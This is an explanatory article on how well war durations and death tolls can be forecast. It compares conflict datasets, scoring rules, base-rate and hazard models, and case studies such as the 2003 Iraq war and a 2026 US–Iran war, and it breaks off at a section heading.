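# How accurately the duration and human costs of wars can be forecast

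## What a war forecast predicts and how it is scored

War forecasting tries to predict how long a war will last, how many people it will kill and what will follow it. Systematic work began with the English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, whose *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (1960) listed more than 300 wars between 1820 and 1949. Richardson devoted little of the book to prediction. *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2013) suggests this was presumably because he doubted that anyone would ever have the data or the computing power. During the Vietnam War, the US Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, promoted an analysis that predicted the United States could outlast the Viet Cong in a war of attrition. Statistical and simulation studies by the political scientist Jeffrey Milstein indicated the opposite, and Milstein turned out to be right.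 Forecasters now also use combat models, expert panels, prediction markets and large language models (AI systems trained on text that can answer questions and state probabilities).

The records of these methods are hard to compare because forecasters who seem to answer the same question have often forecast different quantities.

### Duration, deaths and aftermath

A forecast of a war's duration predicts the time between its start and end dates. A forecast of its death toll may count different kinds of deaths. Direct deaths are those of soldiers and civilians killed in combat and bombardment. Indirect deaths occur later and elsewhere, from hunger, disease and lost medical care caused by the war. Excess deaths are all deaths, direct and indirect, above the number expected without the war. A forecast can also cover whether fighting resumes after the war, and in what form.

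Estimates of the death toll in Sudan's civil war, which began in April 2023, differ widely. *War time mortality in Sudan*, a study by researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, estimates that 61,202 people died in Khartoum State in the first 14 months from all causes, including people who would have died in peacetime. It attributes 26,024 of those deaths to intentional injuries. ACLED, a monitoring organisation that logs violent events, recorded 20,178 deaths over the same period. ACLED notes that its figure covers the whole country, and that the US special envoy was already citing estimates of up to 150,000 dead in May 2024. A forecast of 25,000 deaths made at the outbreak would have been close to the study's estimate of deaths from intentional injuries in Khartoum State, but only a sixth of the highest estimate the envoy cited.

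### Three ways of counting

Most forecasts in this field rest on one of three datasets. The oldest comes from the Correlates of War project, which the political scientist J. David Singer founded in 1963. Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War* defines a war as sustained combat between organised armed forces that kills at least 1,000 combatants within twelve months, and an interstate war as one between recognised states. The count excludes civilians but includes soldiers who die of wounds, or of disease in the war theatre. Where historians give only "casualties", the project's coders assume three wounded for every one killed. Sarkees warns that one source may report two or three times as many deaths as another for the same war. The main files cover 1816 to 2007, and a version organised by pairs of states, described on the project's *COW War Data, 1816–2007* page, runs to 2010, so neither includes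 Russia's war in Ukraine.

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden uses a much lower threshold. It records an armed conflict once fighting that involves at least one government has killed 25 people in a calendar year, and calls it a war in years with 1,000 or more such deaths. It counts civilians as well as soldiers if they die in the fighting, for instance under bombardment. It leaves out deaths from disease and starvation, and counts deliberate attacks on civilians separately as "one-sided violence". For 2025, Uppsala University's *UCDP* release gives about 244,600 deaths in organised violence. A forecast of battle deaths would not cover the 76,500 of these that were one-sided, many of them in massacres after the fall of El Fasher in Sudan.

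UCDP publishes a low, a best and a high estimate of battle-related deaths for each conflict and year. When its coders cannot tell which report is more reliable, they generally use the lower figure for the best estimate. Pettersson (2026), in the *UCDP Battle-related Deaths Dataset Codebook*, writes that the true toll may exceed even the high estimate and is very unlikely to fall below the best one. A forecast that matched the true toll would therefore tend to look too high when scored against the best estimate.

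ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data) has no fatality threshold. Its researchers log single events from news and partner reports and use the most conservative death toll reported. Under the conventions in ACLED's *Fatalities* (2023), "dozens" is recorded as 12, an unspecified number of deaths as 3 or 10 depending on the circumstances, and "casualties" without further detail as zero deaths. Staff revise the entries as better reports arrive, which makes the data useful for month-by-month forecasting, but the "actual" number can change after a forecast has been scored against it.

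### When is a war over?

Duration is easier to measure than deaths for some wars, but datasets use different rules to decide when a war ended. Under the Correlates of War rules, a war ends with a truce or a defeat that stops combat for at least a year. It also ends if twelve months pass without 1,000 battle deaths, in which case coders backdate the end to the last day on which the previous twelve months still met the threshold. In either case, coders can't settle the date until a year later. UCDP uses the date of the peace agreement, ceasefire or victory if there was one. Otherwise, its coders enter 31 December of the last active year, which can add months to the recorded length.

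The 2003 Iraq war has several plausible end dates. The invasion began on 19 March, Washington time, and US Marines took Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's home region, on 14 April, after 26 days. On 1 May President Bush announced from an aircraft carrier that "[m]ajor combat operations in Iraq have ended" (Bush (2003), in *Address to the Nation on Iraq From the U.S.S. Abraham Lincoln*). The White House had already told reporters that the speech would not legally declare an end to hostilities, because "pockets of resistance" remained, according to the official bulletin *Bush To Announce End Of Combat Phase of Iraq War* (2003). The Correlates of War coders end the interstate war on 2 May, after 44 days. They start a new war, "Iraqi Resistance", the next day, and it was still under way when their data end at the close of 2007. In the two years after the speech, nearly 1,600 coalition troops and tens of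 thousands of Iraqis died, according to Democracy Now!'s *Two Years Ago* (2005). A forecast of six weeks would have been almost exact by the coders' dates but badly wrong about when the killing would stop, so the accuracy of statistical forecasts of that war depends on which end date is used.

The split follows from a general rule that Sarkees explains. When a different party takes over most of the fighting, the old war ends and a new one of another type begins. The dataset therefore records the interstate war in Afghanistan as lasting 76 days, from 7 October to 22 December 2001, and lists the long insurgency that followed as a separate war. Anyone who uses the dataset's interstate wars to forecast the next one is counting Afghanistan as a short war.

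The same difficulty affects forecasts of relapse. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl ask when renewed fighting in a civil war continues the old war and when it starts a new one. Correlates of War counts fighting that resumes within a year of a truce as the same war, and fighting that resumes later as a new one. A different cut-off would produce a different relapse rate from the same events.

### Points, intervals and probabilities

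A point forecast gives a single number, such as a war lasting six months. An interval forecast gives a range and a confidence level, such as an 80% chance that the war will last between three and eighteen months. A probability forecast gives the chance of an event, such as a 70% chance of a ceasefire by December, or assigns probabilities to all possible values of a quantity. Point forecasts are the easiest to remember but the least useful to a decision-maker, because a forecast of "six months" doesn't show whether the forecaster is nearly sure or guessing.

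For events that either happen or do not, the usual grade is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten wars a 70% chance of ending within a year, and seven do. Seven forecasts score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and three score (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, for an average of 0.21. The score is "strictly proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. Someone who thinks the chance is 70% should expect a worse score if they say 95% to sound decisive.

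For quantities such as months or deaths, the counterpart is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − H(x)]² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the result will be x or less, and H(x) is 0 for values below the actual result and 1 from that result upward. Suppose a forecast gives equal chances to a war of 3, 6 or 18 months, and the war lasts 9. Between 3 and 6 months, F is 1/3 and H is 0, which contributes (1/3)² × 3 = 0.33. Between 6 and 9 months, F is 2/3 and H is still 0, which contributes (2/3)² × 3 = 1.33. Between 9 and 18 months, F is still 2/3 but H is 1, which contributes (2/3 − 1)² × 9 = 1.00. The CRPS is the total, 2.67 months. For a point forecast, the CRPS is the size of the error, so a forecast of exactly 3 months would have scored 6, and a forecast of exactly 6 months would have scored 3.

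### Why errors are best stated as ratios

A forecast that misses by two months is poor if the war lasted three months and excellent if it lasted six years. Death tolls vary even more than durations. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) at Uppsala University sets its threshold for a conflict at 25 deaths a year, and it estimates that the war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62% of that year's battle deaths worldwide. An average of raw errors across all conflicts therefore mostly reflects how accurate the forecast was for that one war.

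Dividing the forecast by the outcome solves this. Forecasting 10,000 deaths when 40,000 occur is an error of a factor of four, and so is forecasting 40,000 when 10,000 occur. Statisticians usually take the logarithm of the ratio, which makes the two errors equal in size and lets them be averaged. Measurement error is also more symmetric as a ratio. The Khartoum study estimated 26,024 deaths from intentional injury, with a 95% interval of 12,571 to 58,704. The interval extends about 13,000 below the estimate and 33,000 above it, but the ratios are close to equal, at a factor of 2.1 below and 2.3 above.

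Scores based on the ratio of forecast to actual deaths are the same for a forecast of 100 deaths when 200 occur and a forecast of 100,000 when 200,000 occur, though a relief agency would consider the second error worse. Ratios also don't work for months in which nobody dies, so researchers who use monthly counts commonly add one to every number before taking logarithms.

### Benchmarks, calibration and horizon

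A score means little without a benchmark, which is a simple forecast, such as the historical average or "same as last year", that a method has to beat to be credited with skill. The forecaster who had a Brier score of 0.21 on ten wars was perfectly calibrated, since the events given a 70% chance happened 70% of the time, but could not tell the seven wars that ended from the three that went on. Another who gave 90% to the seven and 20% to the three would have scored 0.019. Comparing both forecasters with a benchmark shows this difference in skill. In *Revisiting predictions of war duration*, the political scientists Bennett and Stam (2009) corrected errors in the accuracy they had first reported for their model of how long wars last, then found that the model significantly reduced prediction error relative to a naive one.

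The horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to, matters just as much. Ward and colleagues forecast conflict month by month up to six months ahead. Other projects they describe make forecasts two, five or fifty years ahead. A good record at one month is little evidence of how accurate a forecast made before a war starts will be, because most wars already under way will still be going on a month later.

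### A model can fit the past and still forecast badly

Researchers build a statistical model by adjusting it until it matches known cases, and some of those matches will be coincidental. The proper test is an out-of-sample forecast, which predicts cases not used to build the model. For a long time, few conflict researchers ran this test. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) complained in *The perils of policy by p-value* that the field had produced many statistically significant results but little accurate guidance about where conflict would break out.

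Ward and colleagues later tested one of the most cited models in the field in this way. James Fearon and David Laitin had published it in 2003 to explain why civil wars start, using national income, population, mountainous terrain and similar variables. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it was not built to forecast. They re-estimated it on data up to 1999 and used it to forecast 2000 to 2009, which gave 1,310 cases, 40 of them new conflicts. The number of outbreaks the model caught depends on the probability threshold for an alarm.

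| Alarm threshold | Outbreaks caught (of 40) | False alarms (of 1,270) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 29 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 245 |
| 0.05 | 24 | 495 |

Both outbreaks the model caught at the highest threshold were in Nigeria. At a threshold of 0.1, only about one alarm in seventeen was right, and the model still missed 25 outbreaks. Its overall Brier score was 0.03, close to the perfect score of 0, but outbreaks are so rare that giving every country a zero chance of war every year would also have scored 0.03.

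The test was somewhat harsh. Ward and colleagues froze each country's 1999 probability and let it accumulate, so that by 2009 a country without a war carried the chance of an outbreak at any time in ten years, but they compared that figure with outbreaks in 2009 alone. This helps explain why the probabilities add up to about 81 outbreaks when 40 occurred. In 2000, before anything had accumulated, they add up to 1.9, and 3 occurred. The model also ranked countries poorly within single years, which does not depend much on this choice. Depending on the year, it gave a country with an outbreak a higher probability than one without between 43% and 75% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

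Their own newer model scored far better, but nearly all of its success came from recognising conflicts that had already started. It used monthly news reports of protests, threats and killings. At a probability threshold of 0.5, it identified 199 of the 286 country-months of conflict in the test period, with 33 false alarms. The period contained only four new outbreaks, and the model put none of them above 0.5. It gave Senegal a probability of 26% and Nigeria 11%. For Libya and Syria in 2011, the probability in the month the conflict began was below one in two thousand.

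Even a test on held-out data can overstate a model's accuracy if researchers keep adjusting the model until it does well on that test. Ward and colleagues call this second-order overfitting. They most trust tests on data that the researchers did not have when building the model. Publishing the forecast before the events is the surest way to meet that standard.

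## Past wars as a guide to how long a war will last

The simplest way to forecast a war's length is to look up how long earlier wars lasted. The forecaster picks a set of past wars to treat as similar to the present one (the reference class) and finds how often each outcome occurred among them (the base rate). This takes no knowledge of the armies or leaders involved, so it makes a good benchmark for more elaborate methods.

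freerangestats.info's *Durations of wars* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, does this with the Correlates of War list of interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. The median war lasted 139 days, but the mean was 408. The shortest, the "Football War" between Honduras and El Salvador in 1969, took four days, and the longest, the second phase of the Vietnam War, took 3,734. A few very long wars pull the mean up and leave the median alone. Suppose five wars lasted 4, 60, 139, 400 and 3,734 days. Their median is 139 and their mean 867. If the longest had ended after 500 days, the median would still be 139, but the mean would drop to 221. Someone asking how long a typical war lasts wants the median. A finance ministry budgeting for many wars wants the mean.

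The Correlates of War list leaves out most very short clashes, because fighting that stops within days rarely reaches the threshold of 1,000 combatant deaths. This may explain why some experts quote shorter durations. Chris Blattman, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, told US public radio that he thought the average war of the past 200 years had lasted less than two months (Wong and Woods 2026). Only about a third of the wars on the list were over by day 74. A count that included smaller clashes might well produce Blattman's figure. Such a count would be the better guide to how long a border skirmish will last, but a poor guide for a war that has already killed thousands.

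### The forecast for the Iran war on day 74

On 13 May 2026 the blog's author, who admits to being an amateur in military history, used the list to forecast the war that the United States and Israel had begun against Iran on 28 February. A war that has lasted 74 days can no longer turn out to be one of the short ones, so the calculation drops them. If F(t) is the share of past wars that lasted t days or less, the chance that a war which has reached day a will end by day t is:

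P = [F(t) − F(a)] / [1 − F(a)]

About 0.33 of past wars had ended by day 74, so F(74) is about 0.33 and the forecast is based on the remaining 0.67. Half of those had ended by the time F reached 0.33 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.665. A smooth curve drawn through the list reaches that value at 261 days, which is the median forecast of the war's total length. Replacing 0.5 with 0.1 gives F = 0.397 and 95 days, and replacing it with 0.9 gives F = 0.933 and 1,752 days, so the 80% interval runs from 95 to 1,752 days. The calculation gave the war a 10% chance of ending by 3 June 2026, a 50% chance of ending by 16 November 2026, and a 10% chance of lasting beyond mid-December 2030.

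The blog's author found no trend in war length across the two centuries, which is some reassurance about using nineteenth-century wars. However, the calculation treats truces inconsistently. It counts the Iran war as continuing through a partly observed ceasefire, on the ground that a naval blockade is an act of war. For past wars, it uses Correlates of War data. According to the codebook, Sarkees (2023), *Inter-state Wars (Version 4.0)*, when a truce stops the fighting for more than thirty days, the coders enter an end date, add a second start date if fighting resumes, and leave the gap out of the war's length. The second pair of dates is in separate columns, and the blog's code reads only the first pair. This makes wars with such a break, which most resemble the one in Iran, look shorter than they were. For example, the Second Schleswig-Holstein War ran from February to August 1864 with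 a two-month truce. The official count is 3.6 months of war, but the blog's code stops counting when the truce begins.

### The Iran war from February to December 2026

The opening strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials and commanders. By July the war had killed 13 US service members, more than 3,400 Iranians and dozens of people elsewhere in the Middle East, according to Wong and Woods. The first round of peace talks, held in Pakistan in April, brought no settlement.

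On 14 June, day 106, Pakistan's prime minister announced that the United States and Iran had agreed to end military operations permanently (AFP in Space War, *US-Iran peace deal announced with 'permanent' end to military action*). President Trump signed the agreement three days later, which gave the two sides 60 days to negotiate a final deal on Iran's nuclear programme (Naharnet, *US and Iran sign deal to end war*, 2026). By 27 June they had to agree again to halt tit-for-tat attacks (RFE/RL, *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Officials Say*). The 60 days ran out on 17 August, day 170, without a permanent deal (Scripps News, *US-Iran 60-day ceasefire agreement expires with no permanent deal in sight*, 2026).

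In late October, Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked four ships near the Strait of Hormuz, while Iran and the United States negotiated indirectly over a seven-day ceasefire (CBS News, *Iran War Updates*). On 9 November, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) described diplomacy that might avert "another major round of fighting". The war passed day 261 a week later. On 7 December, day 282, talks had stalled, the United States was still blockading Iranian ports and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though far less intensely than in the early weeks, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

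The war has not ended, at least in the ordinary sense. But several dates in 2026 seemed at the time to mark its end, and the accuracy of the 13 May forecast depends on which one is used.

| Date taken as the end | Length | Median forecast (261 days) | 80% interval (95 to 1,752 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire already in place on 13 May | Under 74 days | War over before the forecast | Does not apply |
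| Deal announced, 14 June | 106 days | 2.5 times too long | Hit |
| Deal signed, 17 June | 109 days | 2.4 times too long | Hit |
| No end by 7 December | At least 282 days | Too short | Hit if the war ends by mid-December 2030 |

The last row fits the facts best, since strikes resumed within ten days of the signing. If the June deal had held, a forecaster who ignored the war's age and quoted the 139-day median would have been off by a factor of only 1.3, closer than the more careful calculation. Whichever of these end dates is used, the outcome is likely to fall inside the interval, because its upper end is 18 times its lower end. A single war can't show whether the method is calibrated, since outcomes should exceed the median half the time even if it is.

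The Correlates of War coders might eventually choose yet another end date. They would not count the June truce as a break, because it lasted little more than a week in practice, according to Al Bawaba's *US-Iran ceasefire expires today* (2026). If the fighting now fades out without an agreement, the project's own documents could give different end dates. The general typology ends a war when deaths over the previous twelve months drop below 1,000, while the codebook for interstate wars uses the last major engagement before deaths fell below the threshold. If most of the soldiers' deaths so far came in the first weeks, the codebook would end the war in early 2026 and the typology could extend it into 2027. The war might also not qualify for the list at all, because the threshold counts only combatants and the toll of 3,400 Iranians does not separate soldiers from civilians.

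Sweijs and Bertolini found in *How Wars End* that about a fifth of wars since 1945 ended in a decisive outcome, almost a third in a ceasefire and a sixth in a peace agreement. The remaining wars, roughly three in ten, had no such event to mark when they ended.

For a war still going on day 282, the same calculation gives a median total of roughly 900 to 1,000 days, interpolating between the blog's published percentiles. That would put the end in the second half of 2028. The median time remaining has risen from 187 days on day 74 to more than 600 on day 282, partly because short wars drop out of the comparison as the weeks pass, leaving a growing share of long ones. Political scientists use hazard models to study whether age itself also makes a war harder to end.

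### How the answer moves with the reference class

Using only recent wars gives a shorter forecast. Fearon and Laitin counted 25 interstate wars between 1945 and 1999 and found a median length of just under three months. At the outbreak of the Iran war, that median would have implied an end in late May. The difference from 139 days is weak evidence that modern wars are shorter, because the sample is small and excludes wars in which either side lost fewer than 100 people.

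*Civil war termination* (2013) puts the median length of civil wars that began and ended after 1945 at about seven years, compared with under three months for interstate wars. Its explanation is that states keep their armies after a peace deal, while rebels who disarm lose the means to enforce it, so rebels often have to fight for all or nothing. Seven years is probably too low, because counting only finished wars leaves out the longest-running ones. Of the 127 civil wars that Fearon and Laitin listed, 25 were still going in 1999. A forecaster therefore has to judge at the outset whether an invasion will turn into an insurgency, as the 2003 invasion of Iraq did, and that judgment can matter far more than refining the statistics.

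Smith and Tasiran (2012), in *The onset of peace*, found that the typical war was longer with a lower death threshold, even though a lower threshold lets in brief clashes. They used the Uppsala data, which start at 25 deaths a year. Their 431 spells of conflict between 1946 and 2007 had a median length of 457 days and a mean of 1,415. The typical war was longer mainly because 346 of the spells were internal conflicts and only 63 were interstate. They also warn that the estimates depend heavily on whether a war with a lull in it is coded as one long war or two short ones.

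The same low threshold lies behind a widely repeated claim about wars that outlast their first year. Early in Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, analysed Uppsala data and reported in *How Does It End?* that 26% of interstate wars since 1946 ended within 30 days and another 25% within a year, while the rest lasted over a decade on average. Two years later, the Stimson Center's *Ending the War in Ukraine* (2024) described this pattern as usual for "conventional wars".

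The CSIS average of more than ten years includes periods when long wars have settled into "sporadic clashes". The longest interstate war on the Correlates of War list lasted 3,734 days, or 10.2 years, so an average above ten years is impossible under that project's rules. Under Uppsala's lower threshold, a conflict can stay active far longer. Interpolating between the percentiles published by freerangestats.info gives a median total duration of about three years for interstate wars that last at least a year. The three-year figure is the better guide for planning the supply of shells, though the longer one may be closer for planning how long a border will stay dangerous.

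Ukraine also shows how two sensible reference classes can produce very different forecasts. CSIS listed earlier Russian and Soviet campaigns that had lasted between two days, in Prague in 1968, and three months, in Finland in 1939 to 1940. The war in Ukraine entered its 1,461st day on 24 February 2026, sixteen times as long as the longest of these. Russia Matters' *Why an Unjust Peace Is Better Than More War in Ukraine* (2026) recalls its author's forecast, made on the war's first anniversary, that the fighting could go on for many more years because major Russian and US wars since the Second World War had lasted over a decade. That forecast has held up far better, but it was made after a year of evidence that this was not a quick punitive campaign. Both classes consisted of wars that Russia or a comparable power had fought, and a forecaster in the first week could not have known from the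 data which one to use.

*When will the 2026 Iran war end* (Burrell, 2026) bases its estimate on past conflicts that ended in a lasting negotiated settlement. These took 598 days on average, which would put a settlement in October 2027. But nobody knows in advance whether a war will end this way, and only 134 of the 374 conflicts in the dataset ended in a signed agreement. The average is also a mean, which a few long conflicts inflate. Burrell had more success forecasting whether the April talks in Pakistan would produce a lasting peace. The Peace Research Institute Oslo has recorded 2,202 ceasefires in civil conflicts between 1989 and 2020, which lasted ten days on average and led to a formal peace agreement 7.2% of the time. On that basis, Burrell wrote on 10 April that the talks had very little chance of success. By day 173 the war had been through three ceasefires. The ceasefire rate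 comes from civil conflicts, so it fits a war between states only loosely.

### From a crisis to a war

The base rates so far are for conflicts already under way. An adviser asked about a threatened war also needs the chance that it will break out, and the choice of reference class can make that estimate useless. Most pairs of countries have no dispute, so the rate of war across all pairs is close to zero in any year. Rao (2026), in *Revenge of the Experts*, points out that nobody expects Indonesia to invade Bolivia, and that starting from all pairs makes almost every warning look hysterical.

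Rao, a researcher at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, recommends starting from crises instead. The International Crisis Behavior project, which covers crises since the end of the First World War, records one when leaders perceive a serious threat, have limited time to respond and face a real possibility of fighting. Of the crises since 1945, about a quarter involved no violence, a third minor clashes, another quarter serious clashes, and 17% full-scale war.

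These odds vary with how a crisis begins. About 61% of crises that began with a violent act escalated to serious clashes or full-scale war, compared with about 19% of those that began with a non-violent military move, such as a mobilisation, and 23% of those that began with verbal, political or economic acts. The first rate is higher partly because a crisis that opens with violence is already closer to serious clashes. Crises also escalated this far more often when leaders saw a threat to their state's existence (69%) than when they saw less at stake (37%). Perceived threat is harder to use in a forecast, because an adviser has to judge what the other side's leaders believe, and those leaders have good reason to exaggerate it.

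A forecaster can multiply the share of crises that become wars by the share of wars that last a given time. If 17% of crises become full-scale wars, and 67% of interstate wars last beyond day 74, then about 11% of crises lead to a war of that length. This estimate is rough because the two projects define war differently. It is still a better starting point for advice in a crisis than the 67%, which applies only to wars that have already begun.

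### Does a war's age tell us anything?

In *Predictions of War Duration* (2025), McRae, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, argues that wars end at random, much as atoms decay, with a half-life of 1.25 years. On this view, how long a war has already lasted does not help predict when it will end, and every attempt to build a model that predicts how long wars will last will fail.

The evidence is a curve fitted to 295 wars between 1480 and 1941, which McRae took from Quincy Wright's *A Study of War* and sorted into one-year bins. The curve is:

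f(t) = (t/τ²) × e^(−t/τ)

Here t is the war's length and τ, the time constant, comes out at 1.80 years. McRae then multiplies τ by the natural logarithm of 2 to get the half-life of 1.25 years. That step is valid for a different curve, the simple exponential that describes radioactive decay. The fitted one is a gamma distribution with shape 2, and under it the share of wars still going at time t is:

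S(t) = (1 + t/τ) × e^(−t/τ)

At the supposed half-life of 1.25 years, 85% of wars would still be going. The share would fall to half only at about 3.0 years.

The claim about age fails for the same reason. The hazard rate, the rate at which wars end among those that have lasted until then, is f(t) divided by S(t):

h(t) = t / [τ(τ + t)]

The hazard, or the rate at which ongoing wars end, is zero on the first day, 0.20 per year after one year and 0.41 per year after five, and it keeps rising towards 0.56. Under McRae's curve, older wars are therefore more likely to end soon, and the expected remaining time shrinks from 3.6 years at the outbreak towards 1.8. A war's age would be uninformative only if the hazard were constant. In the Correlates of War calculation, by contrast, the expected remaining time grows as the war goes on.

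The curve also fits the data poorly. McRae reports a chi-square, a measure of misfit, of 50 on 17 degrees of freedom. If the curve were right, the value should be near 17, and chance would produce 50 or more less than once in ten thousand tries. McRae instead emphasises that the curve accounts for about 80% of the variation between bins. The fit is worst for short wars, which the binning hides. The area under the curve puts about 32 of the 295 wars in the first year, but McRae compares that bin with the curve's height at the end of the year, which gives 52. The bin also groups four-day wars with 300-day wars, so the data could not have shown how many wars end within weeks.

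Even if the claim of randomness is correct, wars can still be forecast in probabilities, just as a physicist who can't predict when an atom will decay can state accurate odds that it will do so in the next hour. But the curve's odds look wrong for wars between states. It implies that fewer than 1% of wars end within 74 days, whereas about a third of those on the Correlates of War list did. The curve was fitted to a list that covers a different period and probably different kinds of war, which may account for some of the gap. For the Iran war on day 74, the curve gives a median total duration of about 1,100 days, while McRae's half-life gives about 530 if a war's age doesn't affect its chance of ending.

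## Statistical models of how long a war lasts

The base-rate calculation for the Iran war used only the war's age, so it would have given the same answer for a tank battle in a desert and a guerrilla war in mountains if both had lasted 74 days. Statistical models of duration use more facts about a war, such as its terrain and the balance of forces. Researchers estimate from past wars how much each feature tends to lengthen or shorten a war, then apply those estimates to a new one.

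### From a hazard rate to an expected length

Most statistical models of war duration are hazard models. They estimate the hazard rate, the rate at which wars end at each age, rather than a war's length directly. The rate can differ with the features of the war. If it is 0.1 per month, about one in ten of the wars still going will end in the next month.

Many researchers assume that war lengths follow a Weibull distribution. The share of wars still going after time t is then:

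S(t) = exp[−(t/μ)^ρ], where μ = exp(b′x)

Here x is the list of a war's features, b is the list of weights that the researchers estimate from past wars, and b′x is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. Because of the exponential, effects multiply instead of adding up. A feature with a weight of 0.7 doubles μ wherever it is present, whether the war would otherwise have lasted a month or a decade. The hazard rate is:

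h(t) = (ρ/μ) × (t/μ)^(ρ−1)

The shape parameter ρ determines how the hazard changes with age. At ρ = 1 it stays constant at 1/μ. Below 1 it falls as the war goes on, and above 1 it rises. The expected length of a war with features x is:

E[t|x] = exp(b′x) · Γ(1/ρ + 1)

The gamma function, Γ, extends factorials to numbers that are not whole, with Γ(2) = 1 and Γ(3) = 2. If μ is 12 months, the expected length is 12 months when ρ is 1 and 24 months when ρ is 0.5.

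These expected lengths are means. The median is μ × (ln 2)^(1/ρ), which gives 8.3 months when ρ is 1 and 5.8 months when ρ is 0.5. A war with ρ of 0.5 therefore has an expected length of two years but a roughly even chance of ending within six months.

### Strategy, terrain and 78 wars

*The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985* (Bennett and Stam, 1996) presents the best-known model of this kind. Bennett and Stam applied hazard analysis to 78 interstate wars, using 17 variables that included the balance of forces, army and population size, troop quality, whether the attacker achieved surprise, how much was at stake, and how democratic and how repressive the governments were.

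In Bennett and Stam's model, strategy and terrain had the largest effects on how long a war lasted. They distinguished three strategies: manoeuvre, which seeks a quick breakthrough; attrition, which wears down the enemy's army; and punishment, which tries to make the war so painful that the other side gives up, as guerrillas do. They coded each war by the combination of the attacker's and defender's strategies, since a war should end sooner when a fast attack meets a static defence than when two armies try to wear each other down. The type of government mattered less than power and military conditions, and on average mobilisation and strategic surprise had little effect.

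Bennett and Stam's model has 17 variables, chosen from 37, but was fitted to only 78 wars, fewer than five per variable. The dataset holds 169 observations, one for each year of each war. Ciflikli (2018), in *Learning Conflict Duration*, a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, replicated 16 studies of war duration and judged this model likely to be over-specified, meaning that it has more variables than the data can support. With so few wars, one or two unusual cases can determine a variable's weight, so a forecast of a later war is a better test of the model than its fit to the original 78.

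### The forecasts for Iraq

Bennett and Stam made such a test in 2003 by applying the model to the war with Iraq, and described the results in *Predicting the Length of the 2003 U.S.–Iraq War* (2006). They could fill in most of the variables in advance, such as population and type of government, but nobody could be sure how the armies would fight, or on what terrain, until the war started. They therefore ran four scenarios with different assumptions about strategy and terrain, and chose 2.5 months as their best guess.

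| Forecast | In days | Against the fall of Tikrit (26 days) | Against Bush's speech (43 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 months | 27 | Almost exact | 1.6 times too short |
| 2.50 months (best guess) | 76 | 2.9 times too long | 1.8 times too long |
| 10.63 months | 324 | 12 times too long | 7.5 times too long |
| 12.27 months | 373 | 14 times too long | 8.7 times too long |

Changing only those two inputs made the longest forecast 14 times the shortest. The best guess was still better than the simplest benchmark, the 139-day median from the Correlates of War list, which would have been 5.3 times the war's actual length if the war ended with the fall of Tikrit and 3.2 times if it ended with the speech. Some of that accuracy came from Bennett and Stam's own judgment, because the model did not estimate which scenario was most likely. If they had expected the conditions behind the 10.63-month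 forecast, they would have done much worse than the benchmark.

A probability forecast would have looked better than the single number. If the hazard is constant, as Bennett and Stam's results suggest, an expected length of 76 days implies a 29% chance of the war ending by day 26 and a 43% chance of it ending by day 43. Both end dates fall well inside the 80% interval, which runs from 8 to 175 days, but a range that wide would have left a military planner unsure whether to prepare for a week of fighting or half a year.

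Bennett and Stam later forecast that the insurgency that followed the invasion would last 83 months, or until spring 2010 if counted from May 2003. President Obama declared the US combat mission over on 31 August 2010, after 88 months, and the last US troops left in December 2011, after about 103. Measured against the withdrawal, the forecast was a fifth too short, which is very good for a forecast of that length. It is less clear that the forecast was right about the war itself, because US troops left on a timetable that the US and Iraqi governments had agreed in 2008, and the Iraqi government went on fighting insurgents, who captured Mosul in 2014.

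The model's best guess is 2.5 months for an invasion and 83 months for one that has turned into an insurgency, a 33-fold difference. It takes the kind of war as an input, so it could not have predicted in February 2003 that the invasion would lead to an insurgency.

### How large the errors are

The 1996 article put the average error of the full model at a factor of about 3.3. McRae, whose claim that wars end at random the previous section examined, repeats this figure in *Predictions of War Duration* and illustrates it with a ten-year war, for which the forecast could be anywhere from 3 to 33 years. But Bennett and Stam had corrected their accuracy estimates 16 years earlier, in *Revisiting predictions of war duration*, so the factor of 3.3 should no longer be used for or against the model. Their corrected estimates use a measure called the proportional reduction in error, which in its general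 form is:

PRE = (error of the naive forecast − error of the model) / error of the naive forecast

A value of 0 means the model is no better than the naive forecast, and 1 means it makes no errors. If the naive forecast missed by ten months on average and the model by six, the value would be 0.4. Bennett and Stam reported a statistically significant reduction in error, but such a reduction can still leave errors too large for planning a war. They also measured it on the wars used to build the model, not on new ones.

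Even a perfect model would leave some error. If a forecaster knew the exact hazard rate of every war, and that rate never changed as the war aged, always forecasting the median would still be wrong by a factor of about 2.6 on average, because a constant hazard spreads wars widely around their median. If the hazard fell with age, with ρ at 0.5, the average error would be a factor of about 7. A single forecast is therefore weak evidence of a model's quality, whether it is accurate or off by a factor of two or three.

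Forecasters can give a very wide range of possible durations. According to McRae, the political scientist Claudio Cioffi-Revilla estimated before the 1991 Gulf War that a war between Iraq and the United Nations coalition could last "anywhere between days and years". The fighting lasted about six weeks. The range was correct, but it would have been little help to a government choosing between war and further sanctions.

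### Why wars resist prediction

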